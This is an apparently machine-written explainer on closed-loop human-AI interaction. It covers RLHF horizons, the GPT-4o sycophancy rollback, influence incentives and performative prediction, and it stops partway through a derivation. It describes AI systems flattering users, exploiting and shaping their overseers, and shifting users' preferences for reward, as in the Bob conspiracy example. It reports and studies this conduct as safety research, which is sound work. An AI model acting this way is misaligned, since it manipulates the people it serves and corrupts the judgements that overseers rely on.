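# Closed-loop and open-loop human-AI interaction: when a system that sees its effects on people gains a reason to change them

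## What open-loop and closed-loop mean for systems that deal with people

Open-loop and closed-loop are terms from control engineering. An open-loop system acts without measuring the results of its actions, while a closed-loop system, such as a thermostat, measures them and adjusts. The terms can also describe how AI systems deal with people. A chatbot, recommender or credit-scoring model is open-loop if its outputs do not depend on how its earlier outputs affected people, and closed-loop if it receives information about those effects and adjusts to them.

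The distinction matters for AI safety because a system can change the people it deals with. Suppose a chatbot's training score rises whenever users are pleased. The score can rise because the answers got better or because they made users easier to please. The question of when closing the loop gives a system an incentive to change people comes up for recommender systems, language models that learn from human ratings, assistants with memory, and systems whose supervisors can correct them or switch them off.

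### The toaster and the thermostat

The textbook chapter *Introduction to Control Systems* uses the electric toaster as an everyday example of an open-loop system. Its timer runs for two minutes whether the bread is fresh, frozen or already burnt. A thermostat is a closed-loop system because it measures the room temperature, compares it with the dial setting, and switches the heater according to the difference. Engineers call that measurement the feedback signal.

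Feedback produces accurate results from imprecise parts. A thermostat's designer doesn't need to know how draughty the house is, because the draught's effect shows up in the next temperature reading. But FBSwiki's *Introduction*, an online summary of a textbook on feedback, notes that feedback can also make a system unstable and that it carries sensor noise into the system's behaviour. Delay often causes instability. A radiator goes on giving off heat after the boiler stops, so the room will get too warm if the thermostat waits until it reaches the target temperature before switching the boiler off. With a powerful heater and a slow sensor, the temperature can swing back and forth. When early engineers tried to make control systems more accurate, they produced oscillations that took longer to die away or never did. James Clerk Maxwell's mathematical theory of the governor followed in 1868.

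A misleading sensor causes a different problem. If a lamp sits under a thermostat, the room gets cold even though the thermostat works perfectly. The thermostat still holds its reading at the target, but the lamp warms the sensor, so the reading is no longer a good measure of the room's temperature.

### A person in place of the room

In a chatbot, the user takes the place of the room. A room's temperature does not turn the thermostat's dial, but a chatbot's user often sets the target for the system that acts on them. The user is also the sensor, since the evidence of success is their rating, reply or purchase. A single answer can therefore affect the user, their feedback and their target at once.

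In *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) note another difference from classical control, which is that giving people information creates a loop that was not there before. Sending a command to a boiler does not make an engineer's description of it inaccurate, but a statistical model of borrowers can become inaccurate once a lender starts sending them their scores, because borrowers respond to the scores and the model's data came from before any were sent.

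Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, supply a notation that keeps the moving parts separate. The state of the world is $s$. The AI's internal state, $z^{AI}$, is its current representation of the interaction, which for a chatbot can be an encoding of the conversation so far. The person's internal state, $z^{H}$, holds beliefs and intentions, and the AI has no direct access to it. Each side acts ($a^{AI}$, $a^{H}$) and each observes something of the outside world ($o^{AI}$, $o^{H}$). From one step to the next, all three states move:

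$$s_{t+1} = f^{s}(s_t,\ a^{AI}_t,\ a^{H}_t)$$

$$z^{H}_{t+1} = f^{H}(z^{H}_t,\ a^{AI}_t,\ a^{H}_t,\ o^{H}_t)$$

$$z^{AI}_{t+1} = f^{AI}(z^{AI}_t,\ a^{AI}_t,\ a^{H}_t,\ o^{AI}_t)$$

The AI's output $a^{AI}_t$ appears in every line. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot recommends taking a bowl. This changes $z^{H}$, since the child now thinks any bowl will do. The child puts a metal bowl in the microwave, which changes $s$. If the child then types "done", $z^{AI}$ changes as well, but the chatbot can't learn from that word that the bowl is metal. The harm came from what the chatbot's message led the child to do, though no single message was dangerous when the chatbot produced it. Bajcsy and Fisac propose safety filters that replace outputs that could lead to such harm, but the equations are useful without the filters.

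They hold fixed the rule that turns $z^{AI}$ into an output. Training a neural network changes that rule by adjusting numbers called weights. With weights $\theta$, the AI's output is $a^{AI}_t = \pi_\theta(z^{AI}_t)$. A conversation changes $z^{AI}$ but not $\theta$.

### Messages, evaluations and adjustments

People who talk about "feedback" from users often don't distinguish between the person's next message, a verdict on the last output, and a resulting change in the system's behaviour. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) separates the steps formally. One operation produces an output, a second turns the output and outside information into feedback, and a third uses the feedback to update the system. The feedback may be a reward, a critique, a preference or a measurement.

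Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check a cover letter and gets a list of faults. If the user replies "Now shorten it", that message changes $z^{AI}$ but doesn't evaluate the list. A thumbs-down is an evaluation, but if the company stores it in a log that nobody opens, nothing adjusts and that loop stays open. If the user mentions being fifteen, the chatbot may switch to simpler words even though nobody has evaluated anything.

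People disagree about how much of this counts as closed-loop. In a comment on Worley's *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* (2024), a post about the risks of systems that can improve themselves, Jordan Reynolds argued that returning text to a model's input does not close a loop unless an evaluation of the earlier output comes back too. This distinction works well for a model that reads its own words but less well for replies from people, because "no, that's wrong" is both ordinary text and an evaluation, and a chatbot can adjust to it in its next answer. Bajcsy and Fisac use a single symbol, $a^{H}$, for prompts, thumbs-up clicks and online purchases, which simplifies the mathematics but hides the difference between evaluations and other input.

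The phrase "human in the loop" adds to the confusion, since it often means only that a person approves the machine's decisions. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that a real loop exists only where people's feedback changes the learner, and that deployed decision systems lack one because their models were trained earlier. This fits a frozen credit-scoring model, but not the chat and coding assistants that companies already retrain on their users' reactions.

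### The vocabulary of reward

When evaluations change a system, they usually do so through reinforcement learning, which trains the system by trial and error towards a higher score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the terms with a thermostat that starts out switching the heater at random.

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its outputs. The thermostat might arrive at the policy "heater on below 70°F, otherwise off". A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt, and the model's weights determine those probabilities.

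*Reward* is the number that training is meant to increase. Lambert's thermostat gets a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

The *horizon* is how many future steps count when training evaluates an output. Suppose the room is at 60°F and each step of heating adds three degrees. If only the next reading counts, heating and idling score the same, namely nothing, and the thermostat has no reason to heat. If three readings count, heating brings the room to 69°F and earns a point. In symbols, training maximises the expected value of

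$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the horizon, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Researchers call a system with a horizon of one step myopic. A longer horizon lets an action earn credit for the situation it leaves behind, and when the situation includes a person, that becomes important.

Nobody can write a formula for the best reply to someone who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation, so developers train a *reward model* to predict human ratings and use its predictions as the reward. If annotators keep choosing warm replies over brusque ones, the reward model learns to score warmth highly.

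Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or *RLHF*, trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences between replies, and train a reward model on those preferences. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its replies higher, usually with a penalty that keeps it from drifting far from the starting model. Lambert reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early case, used about 10,000 examples for instruction training, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

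Standard RLHF has a horizon of one step. The prompts come from a fixed dataset, so no reply influences which prompt comes next. A statistical survey that shares Lambert's title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), likewise reports that many methods treat prompts as independent, though Lambert adds that developers can model a conversation of several turns as a longer problem. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as a control loop in which human feedback is the signal. These descriptions are compatible because they apply at different scales. Within one training run, the reward model stands in for people, and no reply reaches anyone whose later judgement it could change. The loop through people closes when the developer collects new ratings of the new model's replies and trains again.

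### Four places where the loop closes

ChatGPT in the spring of 2025 shows the different loops in one product. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, its underlying model. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions, a fault called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained, tested and withdrew the update.

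The fastest loop is the conversation itself. A user who shows ChatGPT a business plan and then shows annoyance at its criticism can get a gentler assessment seconds later. Only $z^{AI}$ has changed, and if nothing stores the exchange, the effect ends with the conversation.

With stored memory, this can continue across conversations. If the system keeps a note that a user dislikes blunt criticism, the note enters $z^{AI}$ at the start of the next conversation, whether an hour or half a year later. This happens without any change to the weights. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

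Retraining changes $\theta$, and so changes the answers everyone gets, including people who never rated anything. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and on that schedule a click would take weeks or months to affect the weights. The delay depends on engineering and can be far shorter. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns users' reactions into reward and releases new weights for a coding model as often as every five hours. For its autocomplete model, Cursor said it needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

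The developer closes the loop by choosing which version to keep, even when the model itself learns nothing. OpenAI had tried the update in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. Late on Sunday night, after two days of watching live use, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and was finished less than a week after the release.

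The *outer loop*, in which a company selects among systems by their results, is the easiest loop to overlook. A company could freeze the weights, switch off memory and discard every conversation, and its product could still grow more flattering over the years if the company always kept whichever version users rated higher. This selection can favour a behaviour that no training run rewarded.

All these loops can run at the same time. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) classifies feedback loops in automated decision-making by the component that the outcome affects, and it also allows for several to coexist. Loops can also differ in time horizon. OpenAI said in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

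### Why the distinction is one of degree

In control theory a system either has feedback or lacks it, but the distinction is less clear in real systems. Worley points out that no system embedded in the physical world can guarantee that its outputs won't affect its inputs, so what engineers call open-loop is in practice a system that ignores weak and unexpected signals. For example, a translation model may have frozen weights, no memory and no ratings, but if people post its translations online and the posts end up in its successor's training data, they create a feedback loop that nobody designed. Two open-loop systems can also form a closed-loop system if each takes the other's output as its input.

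Worley, who would restrict the building of closed-loop AI, accepts that how closed a system is depends on how much information comes back to it and how much use it makes of that information. A language model with no memory and a short context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) is towards the open end. A coding assistant that its maker retrains every few hours on what users did with its suggestions is well towards the closed end.

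Many loops have no person in them. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a writing assistant that searches the web until it has enough material and double-checks a spelling when its confidence is low. They see no single point at which nested loops like these amount to agency. For influence on people, whether a loop passes through a person matters more than how deeply it is nested. The search and the spelling check bypass $z^{H}$, but when the assistant offers the user sample passages to choose from, the loop runs through the user's judgement.

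### Exploiting and shaping the overseer

An *overseer* is any person whose judgement rewards, corrects, approves or stops a system: an annotator paid to compare answers, a user with a thumbs-up button, a supervisor, a developer who picks between versions. The overseer's rating depends on the output and also on the overseer's state of mind, so it can be written $r(a^{AI}, z^{H})$. Over two steps, the total reward is

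$$r(a^{AI}_0, z^{H}_0) + \gamma\, r(a^{AI}_1, z^{H}_1)$$

and $z^{H}_1$, by the second of Bajcsy and Fisac's equations, depends on $a^{AI}_0$.

*Exploiting the overseer* means gaining reward from weaknesses the overseer already has. The system can do this immediately, without first changing $z^{H}_0$. OpenAI observed that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, and a model that agrees too much in order to get a thumbs-up exploits that preference.

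*Shaping the overseer* means gaining reward by changing what the overseer believes, wants or does later. The gain comes through $z^{H}_1$. For example, a chatbot tells a student on Monday that asking for sources is pedantic. On Tuesday it gives an answer without sources, and the student, who would have marked it down a week ago, approves. Monday's remark may have brought no reward at the time, or even reduced it. With a horizon of one step, the later term disappears from the sum, so Monday's remark gets no credit for Tuesday's approval, while exploitation still earns the same reward as before.

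Shaping is also harder to detect than flattery. An overseer who fell for flattery may recognize it with more time or better information, and the corrected rating then exposes the problem. If the system has changed the overseer's standards, however, the overseer will still sincerely approve on a second look. A check therefore needs a reference other than the overseer's current judgement, such as their earlier judgements or those of people who never interacted with the system.

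A single output can both exploit an overseer's existing credulity and shape the overseer. An annotator reads an answer before rating it, so a confident falsehood may change the annotator's beliefs before the rating is given. If the falsehood immediately earns a high rating, it has exploited the annotator's credulity. If the annotator goes on believing it and uses that belief to rate the next hundred answers in the system's favour, it has also shaped the annotator.

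## When seeing its effects gives a system a reason to change people

A system has an *influence incentive* when changing a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour would raise the system's reward. A closed loop creates this incentive only if the system's outputs can change the person and that change affects the reward. Even then, the incentive affects what the system does only if the training or planning behind its outputs credits them with later reward that results from changing the person.

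### A path through the person

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use a *causal influence diagram* to check whether a system could gain by changing something. One node in the diagram stands for the system's decision, another for its utility (here, the reward), and the rest for whatever else matters. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. An arrow into the decision marks information the system has when it chooses.

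One of their examples is a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. The user arrives with some original opinions, and the system chooses posts using a model of those opinions. The posts then affect what the user thinks, and the user's influenced opinions help determine the clicks. One path through the diagram is therefore

$$\text{posts} \rightarrow \text{influenced opinions} \rightarrow \text{clicks}$$

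Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable exactly when a causal path runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. The influenced opinions lie on such a path. For instance, if emotional users' clicks are easier to predict, the recommender could raise its click rate by showing posts that stir strong emotions. The original opinions also affect clicks, but the decision has no causal path to those opinions, because today's posts can't change what the user thought yesterday.

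The formal definition separates what the posts achieve by changing opinions from what they achieve directly. Suppose the recommender's best policy shows cookery posts. How many clicks would those same cookery posts get if the user held the opinions that a run of political posts would have produced? If the expected number differs, the user's opinions matter to the reward in a way that the recommender can affect. In symbols, let $X$ be the influenced opinions, $d$ the alternative decision, and $o$ what the system observes before choosing. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

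$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid o\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid o\,]$$

where $U$ is the reward and $U_{X_d}$ is the reward when $X$ alone takes the value that $d$ would have given it.

The requirement that the path start at the decision corrected an earlier definition. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) required only a path from the variable to the reward, and by that definition the recommender would have an incentive to control the user's original opinions. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) argued that this definition includes events the system can't bring about, and so overstates the incentives that shape its behaviour.

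A designer can also use the diagram to look for an arrow to remove. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of the user's actual clicks. The posts still affect the user's opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the reward. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked before the posts changed their opinions. If the model was trained on data from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, its predictions bring that influence back into the reward. One fix Everitt and colleagues propose is to train the model on how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it individually.

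The criterion is most useful for ruling an incentive out. If no path in the diagram runs from the system's decision through the person to its reward, the system can't gain reward by changing that person, whatever the probabilities and rewards are. If there is such a path, the theorem guarantees only that some choice of probabilities and rewards would produce the incentive, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it would be. The analysis also covers only a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. Its conclusions depend on the diagram's arrows being correct.

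Systems that talk to people nearly always have this path. A maths tutor whose reward is the student's exam score has a path through the student's beliefs, and needs it to teach well. A chatbot that people rate has a path through the rater's opinion of the answer. Everitt and colleagues describe the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced AI would manipulate its overseer as a case of the same structure, where the path runs through the overseer's behaviour. But the diagram doesn't show whether using the path is teaching or manipulation, or whether a particular system would ever learn to use it.

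### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, define terms for that second problem. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would increase performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training experience, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it performs the behaviour.

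Their example is a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Some users are easier to predict than others, so the score would rise if the hard-to-predict ones left. That incentive exists whatever the training method, but it stays hidden if training only checks whether each prediction matched the click that followed, because such training ignores who comes back the next day. If the company instead runs twenty versions of the recommender side by side and copies the most accurate ones after a week, a version that happened to drive away unpredictable users would score well and be copied. This outer loop of selection reveals the incentive even though the measure of success is unchanged.

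A system may not pursue an incentive even when its training reveals it. A recommender may find it too hard to learn which posts drive people away, have too little data, or find bigger gains elsewhere, such as changing the interests of the users who stay. So when a small model doesn't influence its users, it is hard to tell whether the incentive is hidden from it or the model is too weak to exploit an incentive that a larger model trained in the same way would pursue. Krueger and colleagues therefore built environments so simple that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive its training revealed. In those tests, adding an outer loop was often enough to change what a short-sighted learner did.

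Machine learning developers routinely hide incentives from the systems they train. A classifier could get a perfect mark by memorising the answers to its test, so developers keep the test data out of training. The incentive remains but does no harm while the classifier cannot see the answers. When the incentive is to influence people, the risk is that developers may not realise they are hiding it. A team that switches to better tuning software would expect faster training and have little reason to check whether the product had started treating its users differently.

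Krueger and colleagues also distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. A news recommender with an incentive to preserve opinions might avoid showing readers a persuasive article.

### Observing effects and selecting for them

Whether an incentive is hidden or revealed depends on whether something selects outputs for their consequences. The system's ability to observe its effects on people during use is neither necessary nor sufficient to reveal the incentive.

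Suppose a developer trained a chatbot on individually rated replies and then froze its weights. The loop is still closed within a conversation, but training never compared replies by their effects on the user several messages later, so it could not favour a reply for making the user less demanding in future. Planning can still give the chatbot a reason to change the user. If it can reason several steps ahead and its instructions tell it to get the user to renew a subscription, it may choose an opening message for the mood it will put the user in.

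A system that observes nothing after release can still have learned to change people during training. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that most reinforcement learning for recommenders uses either logged data or simulated users fitted to past behaviour. Suppose a company trains a recommender on simulated users over many simulated months, then releases it with frozen weights, no memory and no feedback. It is open-loop in use, but its training favoured whatever sequence of posts produced the most clicks over those months, including any posts that worked by changing the simulated users' tastes. If real people react as the simulated ones did, the recommender will change their tastes too.

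It can be hard to tell from a system's code how far ahead its training looks. A video site might use what looks like a one-step rule, picking the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. But that watch time depends partly on later recommendations. When the company retrains the predictor on data from the latest version of the system, the next version picks videos that lead to more watch time over the session. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the full session. Real predictions are noisy and audiences change, so it is an open question how close a real site gets to that policy.

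### A reward function that can change

Most training methods treat what a person wants as fixed, but Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. They imagine a user, Alice, who for health reasons tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than reminding her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she ends up sincerely content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

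Their model for such cases is a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a single reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how they evaluate what happens, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. This is the $z^{H}$ of Bajcsy and Fisac's equations. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's action affects the next cognitive state as well as the next state of the world:

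$$P(s_{t+1},\ z^{H}_{t+1} \mid s_t,\ z^{H}_t,\ a_t)$$

The same event can now have several values, depending on which version of the person evaluates it, so a designer has to choose whose evaluation counts. Recommenders that learn from clicks make that choice without anyone discussing it, because every click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Over a horizon of $T$ steps they maximise

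$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1};\ z^{H}_t)$$

which Carroll and colleagues call the *real-time reward*. It sounds respectful, since each moment counts as the person living through it would count it. It also means that the system can raise the total by moving the person into a state that gives higher scores. The authors compare seven other ways of making the choice, and each has its own faults.

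### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the paper's simplest example, a system chooses at each step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob values the content at −100 and inaction at 10. But the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values more of it at 100 and inaction at −100. If the system then does nothing for a step, Bob returns to his natural state.

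Showing him the content at every step costs 100 at the first step and earns 100 at each of the $T-1$ steps after that:

$$-100 + 100(T-1) = 100(T-2)$$

Doing nothing throughout earns $10T$.

| Horizon (steps) | Conspiracy content at every step | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From the third step onwards, influence gives the higher total, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step. Steep discounting does little to remove this advantage. If the interaction has no fixed end and each step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the step before, influence gives the higher total whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.55.

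Ten steps of conspiracy content are worth −1,000 if Bob's natural self judges every step, and 1,000 if his conspiracy-theorist self does. No policy is best by both standards, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*. Asking Bob afterwards won't settle which standard to use, because by then he approves of the content.

The paper uses a second example, with exactly the same numbers, to challenge the idea that the system should always side with Bob's original self. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she assigns a nudge a reward of −100, but the nudge energises her, and she then assigns nudges a reward of 100. Many people who object to what happens to Bob will feel differently about Diana. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule based only on the rewards and transitions can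 turn Bob's system off and leave Diana's on. The model can identify an incentive to influence someone, but deciding whether the influence would be wrong requires other grounds.

One defence of the real-time total is that Bob gains more than he loses if the numbers are right. On this view, if his natural self objects more strongly than −100 reflects, the number should have been more negative. Carroll and colleagues reply that natural Bob could then raise his objection until influencing him no longer raised the total, but conspiracy-theorist Bob could raise his approval until it did, and so on without end.

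The defence also assumes that 100 points from one state of mind are worth the same as 100 points from another. An example in the paper shows how this can produce an absurd result. In one state, a person gives inaction 5 points and influence 0. In the other, they give inaction 25 and influence 20. They prefer inaction by five points in both states, but influence moves them from the first state to the second, where both scores are higher. Over three steps, the plan with the highest total is to influence them twice and then stop, which scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, against 15 for leaving them alone. The total is hard to defend as a measure of the person's good when maximising it means influencing them against their preference in both states.

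### Why a longer horizon can favour influence

Theorem 1 in the paper shows that, for a class of cases like Bob's, only one comparison between long-run average rewards matters, not the exact numbers. The theorem covers finite models, without chance, in which a person has two possible cognitive states. The person starts in one and moves permanently to the other only if the system takes a particular influencing action. If the system can average more reward per step after the person has changed than it ever could by leaving them unchanged, then for every sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises the real-time total will change the person.

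The proof follows the same reasoning as the table. The system loses some reward once when it changes someone, including any it loses during the steps needed before it can change them. If the total loss is $C$ and the later advantage is at least $\epsilon$ per step, influence is ahead by about $\epsilon T - C$ after $T$ steps, which eventually becomes positive however large $C$ is. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he reverts when the system stops influencing him, but the same arithmetic applies to him. If his natural self gave the first piece of conspiracy content a reward of −10,000, influence would still produce a higher total reward from the 113th step. On a site that makes several recommendations a day, that could be about a month.

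The theorem assumes that people have only two states of mind and respond predictably, and that the changed state is the more rewarding one, which may not be true. It also concerns the optimal policy, so in Krueger's terms it shows that the incentive is present, but a real system trained with a long horizon may never learn to influence people.

### When a longer horizon removes the influence

Short horizons can also cause bad influence, so keeping horizons short is not a complete remedy. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline brings more reward than honest news at the moment of the click, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which reduces later reward. Suppose honest news brings a reward of 5 per visit, while clickbait brings 8 once but cuts the reward from every later visit to 1. A recommender that counts only the next visit chooses clickbait.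 One that counts three visits chooses honest news, because it brings 15 in total and clickbait brings 8 + 1 + 1 = 10. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of the reasons YouTube explored longer horizons.

The best policy also depends on how the designer implements the planning horizon. If the interaction ends on a known date, the best policy is to serve honest news until the last visit and then serve clickbait, because there are no later visits for the clickbait to harm. If the recommender instead plans the same distance ahead at every visit, its plan always includes later visits, so it keeps serving honest news.

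Before this paper, researchers had given opposite advice. Krueger and colleagues were among those who favoured short horizons as a way to avoid influence incentives, while the YouTube work pointed towards longer ones. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two by separating three effects of lengthening the horizon:

- More kinds of influence become possible. A plan that needs ten steps can't succeed in a training episode of five.
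- Influence has more time to repay its initial cost, as it does with Bob.
- Long-term costs of influence start to count, as they do with clickbait.

All of these can apply to the same influence. In an example from the paper's appendix, doing nothing earns 1 a step, while influence loses 10 at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. A habit that is unpleasant to acquire and enjoyable for a while, but does growing harm, would follow this pattern. With a horizon of one step, the system can't bring the influence about. With two to five steps it can, but influence earns less than doing nothing. Influence earns more with any horizon from six steps (10 against 6) to fifteen, and less again from sixteen steps (15 against 16) onwards.

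A designer therefore can't find a safe horizon by only lengthening or only shortening it. Real systems can influence people in many ways, each with its own thresholds. In the paper's hypothetical example, a recommender's owner lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait. The clickbait goes, but with the longer horizon, training can now produce a recommender that makes the service addictive.

The length of a horizon also depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a whole reply, standard RLHF has a horizon of one. But a language model produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and if each token is a step, the early part of a reply can change the annotator before they rate it. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF, viewed this second way, to an objective that evaluates everything that came before according to the person's *final* state. That objective rewards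 persuading the annotator by any available means, including flattery and hiding information.

### Influence compared with what

To say that a system influenced someone, one has to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare the system's policy $\pi$ with an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which does nothing at every step. The person's cognitive state may change under inaction too, as people grow up, get bored or read a book. A policy influences the person if it makes any difference to the probabilities of how that state develops:

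$$P(z^{H}_0, \ldots, z^{H}_{T-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(z^{H}_0, \ldots, z^{H}_{T-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for that objective does this.

One advantage of the definition is that it covers keeping people as they are. If a recommender sustains a fascination with extreme diets that a teenager would otherwise have outgrown, it has influenced the teenager's preferences even though they haven't changed.

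The definition is broader than Everitt and colleagues' because it includes side effects. By the path criterion, the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks has no incentive to control users' opinions, because its reward no longer depends on the opinions it has influenced. But if its best policy is to show an angling enthusiast a hundred angling videos, the enthusiast may well end up with different interests, which the broader definition counts as influence. Carroll and colleagues defend this by pointing out that accidental effects on people aren't reliably milder than ones that are useful to the system. However, "incentive" then loses some of its usual meaning. By their own account, an objective that only rewarded acting at random would create an incentive for influence if random actions happened to change people. The broader definition is better for predicting what will happen to users.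 The path criterion is more informative about whether a system would work around a safeguard to go on changing people, because it identifies cases in which the change itself earns reward.

The main weakness is the baseline, because it is often unclear what counts as "doing nothing". A recommender has to show something. Researchers who measure how far social media algorithms amplify content have compared them with a feed in reverse chronological order, random recommendations, other recommenders and no platform at all. Each comparison gives a different estimate of how much the algorithm changed people. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues had to treat serving ordinary news as inaction, a choice they admit was somewhat arbitrary. Chatbots also lack an obvious baseline. If someone asks whether to leave their job, silence, a refusal and a neutral list of considerations could each affect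 what they do.

People's influence on each other further complicates the baseline. If Bob's friends all use the same recommender, switching it off for Bob alone doesn't show what he would have believed without it, because his friends still pass on what they saw. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a whole population rather than Carroll's single user, so the effects of an AI system also depend on who is connected to whom and how much people differ.

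The definition also treats every departure from the baseline alike, whether a system changes someone's taste in biscuits or their politics, and whether the change helps or harms them. A useful tutor would fail any test that allowed no influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes stricter requirements for systems with more influence. A simple model of what people want could be enough for a system with small, temporary effects, while one that persists, personalises or has a large influence would need stronger guarantees. To apply that rule, developers would have to measure long-term changes in what people want, including changes caused by the way the system asks them for feedback.

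## Predictors whose predictions affect what they predict

A forecaster seems like the least intrusive kind of AI system, since it answers a question about the future and can then be checked against what happens. Some forecasts do leave the outcome unchanged. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) points out that icebergs don't respond to a captain's warning.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Suppose a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, so the prediction helps cause the default. If the bank trains its next model on those defaults, it closes a loop through the borrowers, even though the model only produced a number.

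Performative predictions can also make themselves less accurate. In the summer of 2014, one forecast projected 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 if nobody did more to stop the epidemic. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, a post that collects such cases, suggests that the forecast proved far too high partly because it helped to set off the international response.

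Economists noticed the problem long before machine learning. As *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recounts, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani proved that some forecasts can influence an outcome and still come true.

### The stable point and the optimum

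Suppose a study app tells a student each evening how many hours they will work the next day. When the app predicts $p$ hours, the student works $1 + 0.5p$ hours on average, with a variance of $1 - 0.1p$. A higher forecast therefore makes the student work more and also makes their days more regular. The app's expected squared error is the square of its average miss plus the variance:

$$(p - 1 - 0.5p)^2 + (1 - 0.1p)$$

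The developer starts with a forecast of 0 and sees the student work one hour on average. Retraining on that month's data raises the forecast to 1, the student's average rises to 1.5, and the next retraining raises the forecast to 1.5. The forecasts continue through 1.75 and 1.875 towards 2. When the forecast is 2, the student works two hours on average, so further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast a *performatively stable* point.

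An optimiser that accounts for its own effect on the student chooses a different forecast, 2.2.

| Forecast (hours) | Average outcome | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The forecast of 2.2 is too high by 0.1 hours on average, which adds 0.01 to the error. But it also makes the student easier to predict, which removes 0.02. The total error falls by 0.01, so the optimiser scores better with this biased forecast than with an unbiased one.

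Perdomo and colleagues express the difference in general terms. For a model with weights $\theta$, let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from using it, and $\ell$ the loss, or error, on a data point $Z$. Retraining repeatedly computes

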